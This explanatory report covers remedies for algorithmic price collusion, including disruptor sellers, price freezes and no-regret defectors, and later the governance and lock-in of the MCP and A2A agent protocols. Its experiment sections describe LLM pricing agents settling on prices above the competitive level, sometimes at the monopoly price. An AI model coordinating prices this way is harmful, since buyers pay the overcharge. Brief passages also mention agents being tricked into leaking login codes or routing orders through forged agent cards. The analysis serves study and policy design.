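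In 2011 the US Department of Justice persuaded a federal court to stop H&R Block from buying the company behind TaxACT, a do-it-yourself tax program. TaxACT had offered free federal returns to everyone through an IRS-linked program. After larger rivals successfully lobbied for limits on such offers, TaxACT gave the product away on its own website. The judge found the debate over whether TaxACT was a "maverick" unhelpful and relied on evidence that it had competed aggressively and that coordination would be easier without it. In 2020 another court let T-Mobile, which had long advertised itself as the rebel of its industry, buy Sprint, partly because the judge expected T-Mobile to keep competing hard.

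The 2023 Merger Guidelines, which explain how the two federal competition agencies assess mergers, treat the loss of a maverick as one of the main signs that coordination will become more likely. The guidelines also state that a maverick protects buyers only while it keeps the incentives that made it disruptive. In February 2025 the new chairman of the Federal Trade Commission told its staff that the guidelines remained in effect, but they don't bind judges. According to *Are we there yet* (2025), courts have doubted claims of future coordination without evidence that the firms had coordinated before the merger, and have discounted outdated evidence. If sellers have only just adopted pricing agents, there may be no such history to show a court.

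### Why a firm may prefer low prices

Suppose sellers keep to a high price until one of them undercuts, after which the price falls to cost for good. Total profit at the high price is 1 per round. A seller with a share s of the buyers and the capacity to serve a share k earns s per round while the price holds. If it undercuts slightly, it earns k once and nothing afterwards. Keeping the high price is worthwhile if s/(1 − δ) ≥ k, where δ is the discount factor, or equivalently if δ ≥ 1 − s/k.

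| Share of buyers | Share it could serve | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 0.20 |
| 20% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.90 |

A small seller with plenty of spare capacity is the most likely to undercut the colluding sellers, since it gains little from the high price and could win many customers.

A low-cost seller may want a lower price than its rivals do, even if they would match any price it set. If buyers want 10 − p units at price p, a monopolist with a unit cost of c earns most by charging (10 + c)/2, which is 8 if the cost is 6 and 6.50 if the cost is 3. A low-cost seller also has less to fear from a price war. Rivals with a cost of 6 can't charge less than that for long, and at a price of 6 a seller with a cost of 3 still earns 3 on each unit.

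None of these reasons depends on the seller's software. An operator with the same costs, capacity and patience as its rivals has the same reasons to keep the price high, even if it buys an unusual pricing agent. If that agent undercuts the others and loses money as a result, the operator will retrain or replace it.

### Mixed agents and more sellers

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tested how differences between agents affect prices. Most of its agents ran on a fairly small open model from DeepSeek and set prices in the market Calvano and colleagues used, where the competitive price for two sellers is about 1.47. The prompt gave each agent its cost, a discount factor and up to 100 rounds of history. Each condition had ten runs. A run ended when the sellers' prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

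| Two sellers | Average price | Above 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient (δ = 0.95) | 1.80 | 22% |
| Both concerned only with current profit (δ = 0) | 1.47 | about 0% |
| One patient, one concerned only with current profit | 1.62 | 10% |
| Only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Larger model and smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |
| Language model and frozen Q-learning agent | 1.51 | 2% |
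| Language model and Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |

Changing one agent's goal or information lowered the price considerably, while changing its model's size made almost no difference. The larger model tended to set a price and the smaller one tended to follow it, but they took 458 rounds on average to settle, compared with 195 for identical agents.

The pairs with a Q-learning agent never settled. The study's explanation is that such an agent can't interpret the price signals a language model uses to try to cooperate. A simpler explanation is that the Q-learning agent had trained with another Q-learning agent, and such agents rarely keep their learned behavior when their partner changes. The low figures for these pairs also exaggerate the effect, because they include only the lower of the two prices in the final round. Q-learning agents usually need far more than the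 1,000 rounds they had here to learn to collude, so the high price might have returned later.

More sellers seemed to make coordination harder, but the study compared every market with the two-seller price of 1.47. Its own demand formula gives a lower competitive price when there are more sellers:

| Sellers | Competitive price | Price charged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.80 | 22% |
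| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.63 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 1.51 | 15% |

Three agents charged exactly what a monopolist owning all three products would have charged. Five agents never settled on a price. The study put their price only 3 per cent above the competitive level, but it was about 15 per cent above when measured against the right benchmark, even though this figure again uses only the lowest price in the final round. Adding a fourth and fifth seller helped buyers, but prices stayed above the competitive level.

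In a check with another model, GPT-5-mini, replacing one of two patient agents with an agent told to care only about current profit lowered the average price from 2.31 to 2.00, which is still above the monopoly price of about 1.93. An operator therefore can't reliably create a maverick just by telling an agent to be impatient.

### What a single defector can achieve

*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) calculates how far one defector can lower prices. In the paper, the defector is a person who sets prices by hand while the other sellers use AI agents, but the mathematics applies equally to a program.

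In the model, N sellers offer an identical product that costs nothing to make. In each round, every seller picks a price between 0 and 1, and the seller with the lowest price serves all the buyers. The market price is the average winning price over all rounds. The sellers' strategies form an equilibrium of the repeated game, so no seller could earn noticeably more by switching strategies. The market price in equilibrium can be as high as 1.

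The defector switches to a no-regret strategy, a rule whose average payoff eventually matches that of the best fixed price in hindsight. For example, if charging 0.30 in every round would have earned 0.15 on average, the rule must earn about 0.15 or more after enough rounds. Suppose ten sellers have been sharing the market equally at a price of 1.

1. Each seller earns 0.1 per round on average.
2. Because the agents' strategies are in equilibrium, the defector can't earn more than 0.1 by switching.
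3. Because its new rule has no regret, no fixed price would have earned it more than about 0.1 either. A fixed price of 0.5 would have won every round in which all the rivals charged more than 0.5. They can therefore have done so in at most 20 per cent of rounds. For any price p, the limit is 0.1/p.
4. Together, these limits cap the average of the rivals' lowest price. Adding them up over all prices from 0 to 1, and counting any limit above 100 per cent as 100, gives 0.1 × (1 + ln 10), or about 0.33. Buyers never pay more than the rivals' lowest price, so the market price is at most about 0.33.

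If the defector had been earning c, the same steps limit the price to c(1 + ln(1/c)). If N sellers share equally, c is 1/N and the limit is (1 + ln N)/N, which is about 0.85 for two sellers and 0.06 for a hundred.

The theorem applies to any seller that earns at most the median profit, but only up to a constant factor. Among ten sellers, the fifth-lowest earner could have been earning as much as a sixth of the total, since five others earn at least as much. In that case, the four steps limit the price only to at most 0.47.

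Rivals can keep the price above zero by choosing a mild punishment. Suppose the agents charge 1 until someone undercuts them, then charge 0.1 from then on. The defector learns to charge just under 0.1 and serves every buyer, earning about as much as before. Collina and colleagues show that rivals who punish with carefully chosen random prices can hold the market price at about 0.33, so the bound can't be much lower.

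With M defectors, where M is two or more, the market price can't exceed M/e^(M−1), where e is about 2.718. That limit is 0.74 for two defectors, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five. By the same reasoning as before, the defectors can't earn more than the market price, A, between them, so at least one of them earns A/M or less. Substituting A/M for c gives A ≤ (A/M)(1 + ln(M/A)), which rearranges to A ≤ M/e^(M−1). The limit holds regardless of which sellers defect or how many others there are.

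A single defector may fail to disrupt collusion if it was already the highest earner. Collina and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which one seller charges slightly less than 1 and makes every sale, while the others use threats to keep each other's prices at 1. When the first seller defects, it continues to charge slightly less than 1. They therefore suggest that regulators may benefit from enforcing no-regret pricing among less profitable sellers too.

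Agents that adapt to the defector are a bigger problem. Step 2 holds because the rivals keep the strategies they had before the defection, and those strategies made defecting unprofitable. If the rivals learn who has defected and what rule it follows, they can settle on a new equilibrium among themselves in which the price stays close to 1, however many sellers there are. The limit for several defectors still holds in this case because it requires no assumptions about the other sellers. A regulator facing capable agents would therefore do better with five disruptors than with one.

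Real markets also differ from the model. Buyers often have favourite brands, and a seller may not have the capacity to serve everyone. The agents may not be in equilibrium either. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that almost all of their Q-learning agents could have earned more with another policy. The result for a single defector requires only that each seller earns at least as much with its agent as it would with a no-regret rule. This is a weaker condition than equilibrium, but nobody has checked whether deployed agents meet it.

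### Paying a seller to disrupt

A seller rarely has a reason to defect, because the agents' equilibrium makes defection unprofitable. Gal (2023), in *Limiting Algorithmic Coordination*, proposes that a regulator or a group of buyers pay one supplier to run a disruptive algorithm that charges low prices for a time. She describes the algorithm as adding noise on the supply side, since sellers find it harder to coordinate when market conditions appear to change. The low price also takes customers from sellers that don't match it.

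The suppliers would do best if they all turned the offer down. But one that refuses while a rival accepts will lose customers and get no subsidy, so each has a reason to accept. The regulator could auction the role to find the smallest payment that would be enough. Gal notes that the payment must also cover any losses the supplier expects from retaliation once the subsidy ends, and that the regulator needn't tell the other sellers when it will end.

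She sets three conditions for success. The disruptor must be able to take many customers, or at least appear able to. The products must be fairly similar, or buyers will stay with their usual brand. The product must stay on sale longer than the disruptor takes to expand.

A disruptor's capacity affects whether its rivals will match its low price. Suppose the rivals earn 10 on each buyer at the high price and would earn 4 at the disruptor's price. If the disruptor can serve only 10 per cent of buyers, its rivals can keep the high price and earn an average of 9 per buyer in the market, compared with 4 if they matched the low price. They gain by matching only if the disruptor could otherwise take more than 60 per cent of buyers.

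Gal acknowledges that regulators may lack the technical skill for this remedy, and that firms may invest less or stay out of concentrated markets if they expect the state to support a cheap rival. The remedy could also go too far and distort prices. She therefore recommends simulating a disruptor's effects beforehand, giving the sellers a chance to restore competition voluntarily, and using the disruptor only where the harm is large and no milder remedy would work as well.

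### Freezing one seller's price

Gal's other proposal is that when a regulator finds high prices that probably come from coordination, it should order one seller to freeze its price for a limited period. The others can then undercut that seller without immediate retaliation.

In the two-seller price game, a seller whose rival's price is frozen high earns 15 per round by undercutting it and 10 by keeping its own price high. If the rival responds after the freeze by pricing low forever, the seller then earns 6 per round. For a freeze of k rounds and a discount factor of δ, undercutting is more profitable if 5(1 − δᵏ) > 4δᵏ, or δᵏ < 5/9. The freeze must therefore last at least six rounds at a discount factor of 0.9, and at least 59 rounds at 0.99. Gal raises a related concern that algorithms playing over many periods may find it profitable not to undercut the frozen seller.

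The threat of a freeze might also lower prices by itself. In Gal's example, the regulator will freeze the price of one of five firms, so each has a 20 per cent chance of being chosen. A freeze would cost the chosen firm $1 million in lost sales. A firm that can avoid the risk by charging less would give up to $200,000 in profit to do so. To keep the sellers uncertain, the regulator would choose the firm at random and announce the dates only shortly beforehand.

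A freeze would need similar products, frequent small sales, and rivals with enough capacity to serve the frozen firm's customers. A freeze that lasted too long could drive that firm out of business and leave the market more concentrated. A competition authority would also have to forbid a firm from cutting its price, which would be hard to explain to the public. Gal calls the freeze a thought exercise rather than a call for action.

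### A warning, a penalty and a new seller

Garra tested three measures to lower the prices that language-model agents set. One was adding a new seller, which is somewhat like a disruptor. Pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents used Fish and colleagues' two prompts, the second of which encourages more aggressive pricing. Garra ran each combination of prompt and measure seven times, for 300 rounds each, and the table gives average prices over the last 50 rounds.

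| Measure | First prompt | Second prompt | Competitive price | First-prompt runs above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected-damages penalty | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 | 3 of 7 |
| New seller | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.39 | 0 of 7 |

The warning told agents that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and might penalise sustained high prices. It helped under the first prompt, but prices in most runs stayed above the competitive level.

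The penalty reduced the profits shown to the agents, who were given no explanation. In each round, the program calculated a seller's overcharge, which was its price above the competitive level multiplied by its sales. It kept a running total by adding 15 per cent of the new overcharge to 90 per cent of the old total. It then multiplied the total by a probability of detection that rose when prices stayed high, and subtracted the result from the seller's profit. If both sellers held the monopoly price, the penalty would eventually take about 99 per cent of the overcharge, leaving them little reason to keep prices high. A real regulator would struggle to impose such a penalty because it would need to know the competitive price.

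The new seller was a program that set a random price between about 1.43 and 1.52 in every round, regardless of what the agents did. Adding a third seller lowers the competitive price, which Garra recalculated as 1.39. Under the first prompt, the agents' average price fell by about 40 cents, far more than the 8-cent fall in the competitive price. But Garra acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of disrupting collusion from that of ordinary competition. The new seller's prices varied by only 9 cents, so the fact that they stayed near the competitive price probably mattered more than their randomness.

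These results are exploratory because the experiment used one model and seven runs per condition. The new seller was also present from the first round, so the experiment shows that it could prevent high prices from forming but doesn't test whether it could break up existing collusion. A better test would let two agents settle on a high price before adding the new seller, then remove it to see whether the high price returned.

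### Who pays, and for how long

A disruptor can succeed where an operator acting alone would fail if someone else bears the disruptor's losses and keeps its agent from relearning the high price. In the two-seller game with a discount factor of 0.9, a subsidy worth 31 would cover the loss from pricing low permanently. The subsidy would have to depend on the prices the seller actually charged. Otherwise, the seller could take the money and let its agent return to the high price.

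The subsidy might have to continue indefinitely, since the other sellers would have a reason to raise prices again once the disruptor left.

Buyers could often afford to compensate the defector. In the ten-seller example, the defector earned 0.1 per round before defecting, so it can't lose more than that. If the price falls from 1 to 0.33, buyers save 0.67, so they could replace the defector's entire former profit and still save 0.57. But thousands of small buyers would benefit whether or not they contributed, so most would leave the cost to others. Gal therefore expects that government money may be necessary even if a consumer association or a large customer runs the disruptor.

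Some disruptors may be profitable without a subsidy. Under Garra's demand formula, a new seller charging about 1.47 against agents charging 1.33 would serve roughly a fifth of potential buyers and, before entry costs, earn about four-fifths as much as each agent. In such a market, removing obstacles to entry could be cheaper than paying an existing firm to act as the disruptor.

### How rivals could respond

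The other sellers have reason to buy the disruptor. In the ten-seller example, the nine rivals together earned 0.9 per round at the high price and earn at most 0.33 after the defection. Restoring the old price is therefore worth at least 0.57 per round to them, more than five times what the defector used to earn. Merger control may stop a purchase, as it did with TaxACT, but rivals could instead offer the disruptor a lucrative supply contract. A subsidy agreement would have to forbid such deals.

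If rivals match the disruptor's price, buyers get lower prices, but the disruptor may gain few extra customers and depend entirely on its subsidy. Rivals that know when the subsidy ends can match the disruptor's price until then and raise their own the next day.

Rivals could also isolate the disruptor by persuading suppliers not to deal with it or lobbying for rules that exclude it, much as TaxACT's competitors lobbied against its free offer. Agents might learn, without instructions, to ignore one cheap seller and keep matching each other's prices. This would be easiest if the disruptor had little capacity or a recognisable pattern of prices. Hiding the disruptor's identity or using several disruptors would help prevent this, but either would make it harder for the public to check what the regulator was doing.

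### Honest sellers and useful cooperation

High prices don't prove collusion. Costs may have risen for every seller, or one seller may charge more because it spent heavily on a better product. A subsidised rival could drive these sellers out of the market even though they had done nothing wrong. In Garra's experiment, the new seller pushed the agents' prices below the competitive benchmark, and he notes that this may reflect excessive pressure. Requiring a disruptor to charge at least its own unit cost would protect equally efficient rivals, but not a seller whose costs are higher because it offers better service. The regulator would therefore still need to know why prices were high.

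The same methods could damage cooperation that people want to keep. Suppose purchasing agents limit how many fish they buy so that a fishery can recover, and each complies only while the others do. A company that wanted cheap fish could deploy a few agents that ignored the limit, and the rest might then abandon it too, just as colluding sellers abandon a high price. A good protocol is less vulnerable, because a few agents that abandon it usually give the rest no reason to follow. Disruption is most dangerous to arrangements in which each participant would profit by breaking the rule while the others kept it, which include cartels but also many agreements that protect a shared resource.

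## Agent communication protocols and who can change them

The stability that protects a good protocol from a few disruptive agents also makes a bad one hard to replace. Two protocols have become common among deployed agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other. Both are less than two years old and still changing, so their flaws may be easier to fix now than later.

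### What holds a standard in place

In the hundred-agent protocol market, operators stayed with the old protocol, A, only because of a network effect, meaning that A was worth more to each of them because the others used it. A real standard also has an installed base, which is all the equipment and software that already uses it. In July 2026, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code programmers use to add MCP to a product (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated systems that rebuild software probably account for many of these downloads, so the number of products must be far smaller. A large installed base also attracts complementary tools, such as test programs and hosting services, that work only with that standard.

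Switching costs are what a user pays to change even if everyone else changes too. In the protocol market, moving everyone from A to B raises each operator's income by 2 a round, which is worth 20 today at a discount factor of 0.9. If rewriting and testing an agent costs 12, operators who stay on A are trapped, because they would all gain by moving together. If it costs 25, they are right to stay on A, even though B is the better protocol.

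### How early adopters decide

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in a 1989 article how chance can decide which of two technologies wins. In his model, two kinds of adopter with opposite preferences arrive one at a time in random order. Suppose they are retailers and banks, each making a permanent choice between protocols A and B. When the protocols are equally popular, A is worth 2.5 points more than B to a retailer, and B is worth 2.5 points more than A to a bank. Each earlier adopter of a protocol adds 1 point to its value for later adopters. Retailers therefore pick A and banks pick B, unless the other protocol is at least three adopters ahead.

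| Arrival | Choice | On A | On B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | A | 1 | 0 |
| Bank | B | 1 | 1 |
| Retailer | A | 2 | 1 |
| Retailer | A | 3 | 1 |
| Retailer | A | 4 | 1 |
| Bank | A | 5 | 1 |

The sixth arrival would have preferred B but picks A, because A's lead of three outweighs that preference. Every later arrival also picks A. If the third, fourth and fifth arrivals had been banks, everyone would have ended up on B. With retailers and banks equally likely at each step, one protocol gains a decisive lead after nine arrivals on average.

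Arthur called this process increasing returns to adoption. In another of his examples, adopters all have the same tastes but still end up with the worse technology. Technology A is worth 10 to the first adopter and gains 1 for every ten adoptions. Technology B starts at 4 but gains 3 for every ten. The first adopter picks A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and so on. After 50 adoptions, A is worth 15. B would have been worth 19 after the same number, but nobody has adopted it, so it is still worth 4.

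These adopters choose once and consider only the immediate benefit, and no owner promotes either technology. An owner of B could have paid the first thirty adopters to choose it. Both technologies can also survive if the benefit of extra users levels off early. Agents can often run two protocols at once, which further weakens the argument for lock-in.

### Waiting for somebody else to move

Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in 1985 that firms sharing an old standard will switch to a better one if they all prefer it and know this about each other. The last firm to decide will switch if the rest have, so the firm before it can safely switch too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier firm. The operators in the protocol market behaved differently because they compared only their current incomes. A far-sighted operator who was certain that the others would follow would accept a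 brief loss.

The chain can break when firms don't know each other's preferences. Suppose two firms can each move today, or wait and follow tomorrow. A keen firm gains 2 if both move and loses 4 if it moves alone. A reluctant firm never moves. If a keen firm thinks the other is as likely to be reluctant as keen, moving first is worth ½ × 2 − ½ × 4 = −1. If it waits, it loses nothing and can still follow. Two keen firms will therefore both wait and stay on the old standard, although each would gain if both moved. Moving first is worthwhile only if the probability that the other firm is keen is above two-thirds.

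Farrell and Saloner found that firms can solve this problem by telling each other what they want. But talking can also block a useful change. If one firm would gain a lot and the other would lose a little, the second might reluctantly follow once the first moved. By announcing its opposition beforehand, the second firm can stop the first from moving at all.

In a 1986 article they added to their model new users who arrive over time. The first people to adopt a new technology have few others to use it with, while later arrivals get the benefit, so a good technology may never get started. Newcomers can also rush to a new technology and leave existing users with a shrinking network. The harm to existing users then has to count against the benefit to the newcomers.

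### The dispute over QWERTY

The economic historian Paul David made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of lock-in, in an article also published in 1985. On his account, the designers of the 1870s arranged the keys partly to stop neighbouring typebars from jamming. Typists learned the layout, so employers bought machines that had it, which led more typists to learn it. The layout stayed even after later machines no longer had the jamming problem. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in the 1930s, and David cited US Navy experiments in which faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

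Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the Navy's report had compared its groups of typists unfairly, and that Dvorak, then a naval officer and time-and-motion expert, may have taken part in the study. They gave more weight to a 1956 government study by Earle Strong, in which ten retrained typists needed more than 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the Dvorak layout. With further practice, they improved less than typists who had stayed with QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis also cited ergonomic research that put Dvorak's advantage at a few per cent. Dvorak's supporters have in turn accused Strong of bias.

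If retraining takes 100 hours and makes a typist 5 per cent faster, the typist must type for about 2,100 hours to recover the time, which is roughly a year of full-time typing rather than ten days. A modern typist can also change layout in a computer's settings without asking anybody, so most people now stay on QWERTY because relearning takes effort, and network effects matter little. The case therefore fails to show a large loss, but it doesn't refute Arthur's or Farrell and Saloner's models, in which such a loss is possible.

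To show that an agent protocol does real harm by persisting, a researcher would need evidence that:

1. a working alternative existed when operators could still have chosen it, or exists now;
2. people other than its designers measured its advantage in real use;
3. the advantage exceeded the full cost of changing, including any period of running both;
4. operators stayed because their partners did, and not because they doubted the alternative.

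The last is the hardest to establish. Firms that run all the agents on a private network would be a useful comparison, since they can switch without waiting for anyone else. If many of them used B internally but still used A with outsiders, lock-in would be a good explanation for their continued use of A.

### One order, two protocols

Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, describe a restaurant manager's agent that urgently needs an ingredient. Under the current specifications, MCP 2026-07-28 and A2A 1.0, the order would go roughly like this:

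1. The manager's agent sends an MCP request to the restaurant's inventory system. The request states which version of MCP it uses. If the system doesn't support that version, it returns an error that lists the ones it does support, and the agent can try again with a version they share.
2. The agent looks up a supplier's agent by fetching its agent card, a file at a fixed address on the supplier's website. The card lists what the agent can do, how to log in, and which interfaces it offers, in order of preference. Each interface has its own web address, message format and A2A version.
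3. The manager's agent picks the first interface it can use and sends its order with a header declaring version 1.0. If the supplier's agent doesn't support the declared version, it rejects the request.
4. The supplier's agent opens a task, which has its own identifier, and reports progress on it. If the ingredient is out of stock, the agent can pause the task to ask whether a substitute will do. The manager's agent never sees the supplier's model, tools or private records.
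5. Two more protocols handle the purchase. One structures the checkout, and the other proves that the restaurant authorised the payment.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) names each version after the date of its last incompatible change. According to its versioning rules, the server accepts or rejects each request separately, whereas clients and servers used to agree on one version when they first connected. To handle old software, A2A treats a request without a version header as version 0.3, the last version before 1.0 (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*).

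Both protocols let an agent support old and new versions at the same time. A supplier can list the same service twice on its card, once for 1.0 and once for 0.3, and keep all its customers while it upgrades. An operator who can do this doesn't need to wait for enough others to switch. But attackers can exploit any weakness in 0.3 for as long as the supplier accepts that version.

### Boards, committees and maintainers

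Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and controlled it for about a year. On 9 December 2025 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, created the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) to take over MCP. Block contributed goose, a program for running agents, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving agents instructions about a software project.

Google launched A2A later, in April 2025, and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. IBM merged its own competing protocol into A2A in August 2025. A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026, according to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* reports that the foundation had by then grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250.

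The members' companies and the people who decide on the protocols sit on different bodies:

| Body | Main decisions | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation's Governing Board | Strategy and budget | AWS (chair), Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Cloudflare, Anthropic, Bloomberg, and Shopify for the second membership tier |
| Foundation's Technical Committee | Which new projects may join | Anthropic (chair), Microsoft (co-chair), Block, OpenAI, Google, Cloudflare, Bloomberg, AWS |
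| MCP's core maintainers | Changes to MCP | Eight individuals, including two lead maintainers with a veto |
| A2A's steering committee | Changes to A2A | One employee each from Google, Microsoft, Cisco, AWS, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM |

The first two rows follow the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* page and committee list as of July 2026. Platinum membership, which costs $350,000 and is no longer offered, includes a guaranteed board seat, according to the foundation's *Members* page. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) describes the committee's job as setting requirements for new projects and reviewing applications. Neither the board nor the committee votes on the wording of MCP.

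Anyone can propose a change to the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The core maintainers meet every two weeks to vote on proposals, and the lead maintainers can veto any decision. The lead maintainers also appoint and remove the other core maintainers. Under MCP's governance rules, all of them serve as individuals, and no company has a reserved seat. The project chose this partly to prevent any single organization from taking control. But the published rules don't limit how many maintainers may work for one company. The two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, both work for Anthropic, so employees of the company that invented the protocol still have the final say.

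By contrast, the March 2026 governance rules for Agent2Agent (A2A) let eight companies each appoint a committee member and replace that person at will. A meeting requires half the committee, and a majority of those present can approve a change, so three companies could in principle be enough. The rules call for a new committee composition 18 months after the project's start, which would be around the end of 2026. According to Ghumare, A2A's public meetings and version policy have continued within the new foundation.

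Another group of maintainers can change the SDKs, the code that most developers install, and does so on its own schedule. A2A has SDKs in six programming languages. Version 1.0 of the protocol became final in March 2026, but the JavaScript SDK did not fully support it until 22 July.

### From a published version to a working one

Protocol maintainers can publish a new version, but they can't install it on other people's servers. According to the release notes for MCP's July candidate, reproduced in *MCP*, SDKs would adopt it at their own pace, and the old version might stay in use for an undetermined time.

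Hosting companies have more direct power over the agents and tools they run. In June 2025, MCP's specification set out a stronger login method for remote servers. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) later probed servers from outside and found that 35 per cent of the independently hosted ones required no login, compared with none on Smithery, a hosting platform that routes all connections through its own login system. The sample was small, with detailed data on only seven open servers, and some open servers may offer nothing that needs protection. Still, the most likely explanation for the difference is that Smithery requires a login instead of leaving the choice to its customers.

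### How MCP removed its sessions

Under the November 2025 version of MCP, an agent and a server began by exchanging setup messages, and the server could then assign the agent a session ID. This made servers harder to run for large services, which spread requests among many copies of a server. They had to either send all of an agent's requests to the same copy or have all the copies share a database of sessions.

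Proposals 2575 and 2567 removed the greeting and the sessions. Each request now contains everything the server needs to handle it, including the protocol version and the sender's capabilities. A server that must keep information between requests, such as the contents of a shopping basket, gives the agent a label to send back with later requests. The maintainers froze the text on 21 May 2026 and allowed ten weeks for testing, according to *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification* (Reyes, 2026).

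The change broke compatibility, since software written only for the old version expects a greeting. The maintainers didn't set a date for ending the old version. Servers and agents may support both, and the four main SDKs do. Some less central features stay in the new version, but the maintainers have marked them for removal after at least twelve months. An exception in the policy can shorten this period, but operators still get ninety days to replace a feature.

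Large vendors adopted the new version quickly. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP*, GitHub updated its server before the official release and no longer needed a database read for every request. Cloudflare supported the new version from the first day. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* describes a gradual rollout across the company's products. These announcements come from companies that had reason to celebrate, and none gives the share of all deployed servers or requests that use the new version. Backward compatibility also makes that share harder to determine, because an operator who does nothing stays connected.

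GitHub saved money by changing, whatever its users did, which may explain why uptake was fast. In the protocol market, the first operator to add B while keeping A pays a fee of 0.5 and gets almost nothing for it. If B also cuts running costs by 0.8, even the first operator gains, so a change of this kind spreads without coordination.

The same release contained a security fix that depends more on outside parties. An agent that uses several login services could be tricked into handing one service's login code to another, possibly malicious, service. The Model Context Protocol changelog (2026) recommends that login services include their name in each reply, and it requires agents to check the name if it is there. An agent that follows this rule can still be exposed when a login service leaves the name out. Making the name compulsory would have prevented this, but it would also have cut agents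 off from every login service that hadn't yet upgraded.

### Does open governance help?

Shared control protects operators from a vendor that might change a protocol's terms once everybody depends on it. If Google alone owned A2A, it could add features that worked well only on its own cloud. A2A's current committee includes several of Google's competitors, who would probably object. MCP's licence also allows anybody to copy the specification and develop a rival version, but the threat of a rival is limited because it would start with no users.

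The same structure may preserve a poor design that suits most of the insiders. Seven companies sit on both the foundation's board and its Technical Committee, and they have built products around the existing protocols. When IBM merged its protocol into A2A, developers had fewer incompatible systems to deal with but one fewer alternative to compare. A new protocol can still grow outside the foundation, as the existing ones did, though it would compete with one that the largest cloud companies support.

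MCP's removal of sessions is evidence against the gloomier view, since the maintainers discarded a central part of the design within two years. But the change saved money for the large companies that ran the servers. A better test would be a change that burdens these companies and mostly benefits others.

Signed agent cards come closer to such a test. An attacker can copy a trusted supplier's card and change only the web address, so that orders go to the attacker. A2A 1.0 defines a digital signature that reveals the change, and the SDKs include code for it, but agents may still accept unsigned cards. An operator that refuses them on its own loses every supplier that hasn't signed. If stolen orders cost the operators more than signing does, they are in a participant trap and should welcome a rule requiring signatures. If their customers bear most of the loss, the companies on the committee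 have less reason to hurry, however open their meetings are.

Open governance therefore seems to protect well against control by a single owner, but less reliably against a flaw that all the members can tolerate. It would protect better against such flaws if customers, small operators and independent security researchers could vote as well as attend meetings.

### NIST's initiative

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) may give some of those interests a public forum. In February 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-written standards and American participation in international standards bodies, encourages open-source protocols for agents, and funds research on agent security and identity. NIST has also asked for public comments on how organisations should identify agents and limit what they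 may do.

NIST doesn't run MCP or A2A, and companies are free to ignore its standards. But it could have people with no stake in the result carefully compare the protocols, which the QWERTY dispute lacked for decades. A public endorsement might have a larger effect than the tests, because every operator would know that the others had seen it. That would help a better protocol spread, but an early endorsement of a flawed one would strengthen its lead.

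### Gateways between protocols

A gateway is a program that sits between agents and the systems they use, and controls the traffic. Some gateways also translate, so that an agent using one protocol or version can deal with a partner using another. Translation reduces the loss from moving early. Suppose a gateway in the protocol market makes a deal between an agent on A and an agent on B worth 3 to each, instead of nothing. When a share x is on B, the payoffs become:

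- on A: 4(1 − x) + 3x
- on B: 6x + 3(1 − x)

B is now better once x exceeds 25 per cent, down from 40. The first operator to move earns 3.03 instead of 0.06.

Translation also makes it easier to stay on the old protocol. When 99 agents have moved to B, the last one on A earns 3.01 with the gateway and 0.04 without it. Moving to B would raise its income to 6, a gain of 2.99 with the gateway and 5.96 without it. If the move costs the equivalent of 4 a round, the last operator will move only if there is no gateway. A gateway can therefore help start a change and then keep it from finishing, unless its owner eventually stops translating the old protocol or charges more for it.

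Translation breaks some protections. If a gateway rewrites the web address on a signed agent card so that orders pass through it, the supplier's signature no longer matches. The gateway can sign the new card itself, but buyers then have to trust the gateway instead of checking the supplier's signature. The gateway also has to read the messages it translates, which makes it a target for thieves. And if most operators rely on one company's gateway, that company can decide which versions of the protocol still work, regardless of what the protocol's maintainers have published.

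## What marketplaces and model suppliers can do

A company whose gateway carries most operators' messages can change how all their agents deal with each other without owning any of the agents. Marketplaces and model suppliers have similar reach. A marketplace decides which offers buyers see, what sellers' agents learn about one another, how quickly they may change prices, and who may trade. A model supplier decides how the model inside many operators' agents behaves, when an old version stops working, and what customers may use the model for.

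### Showing buyers the cheaper seller

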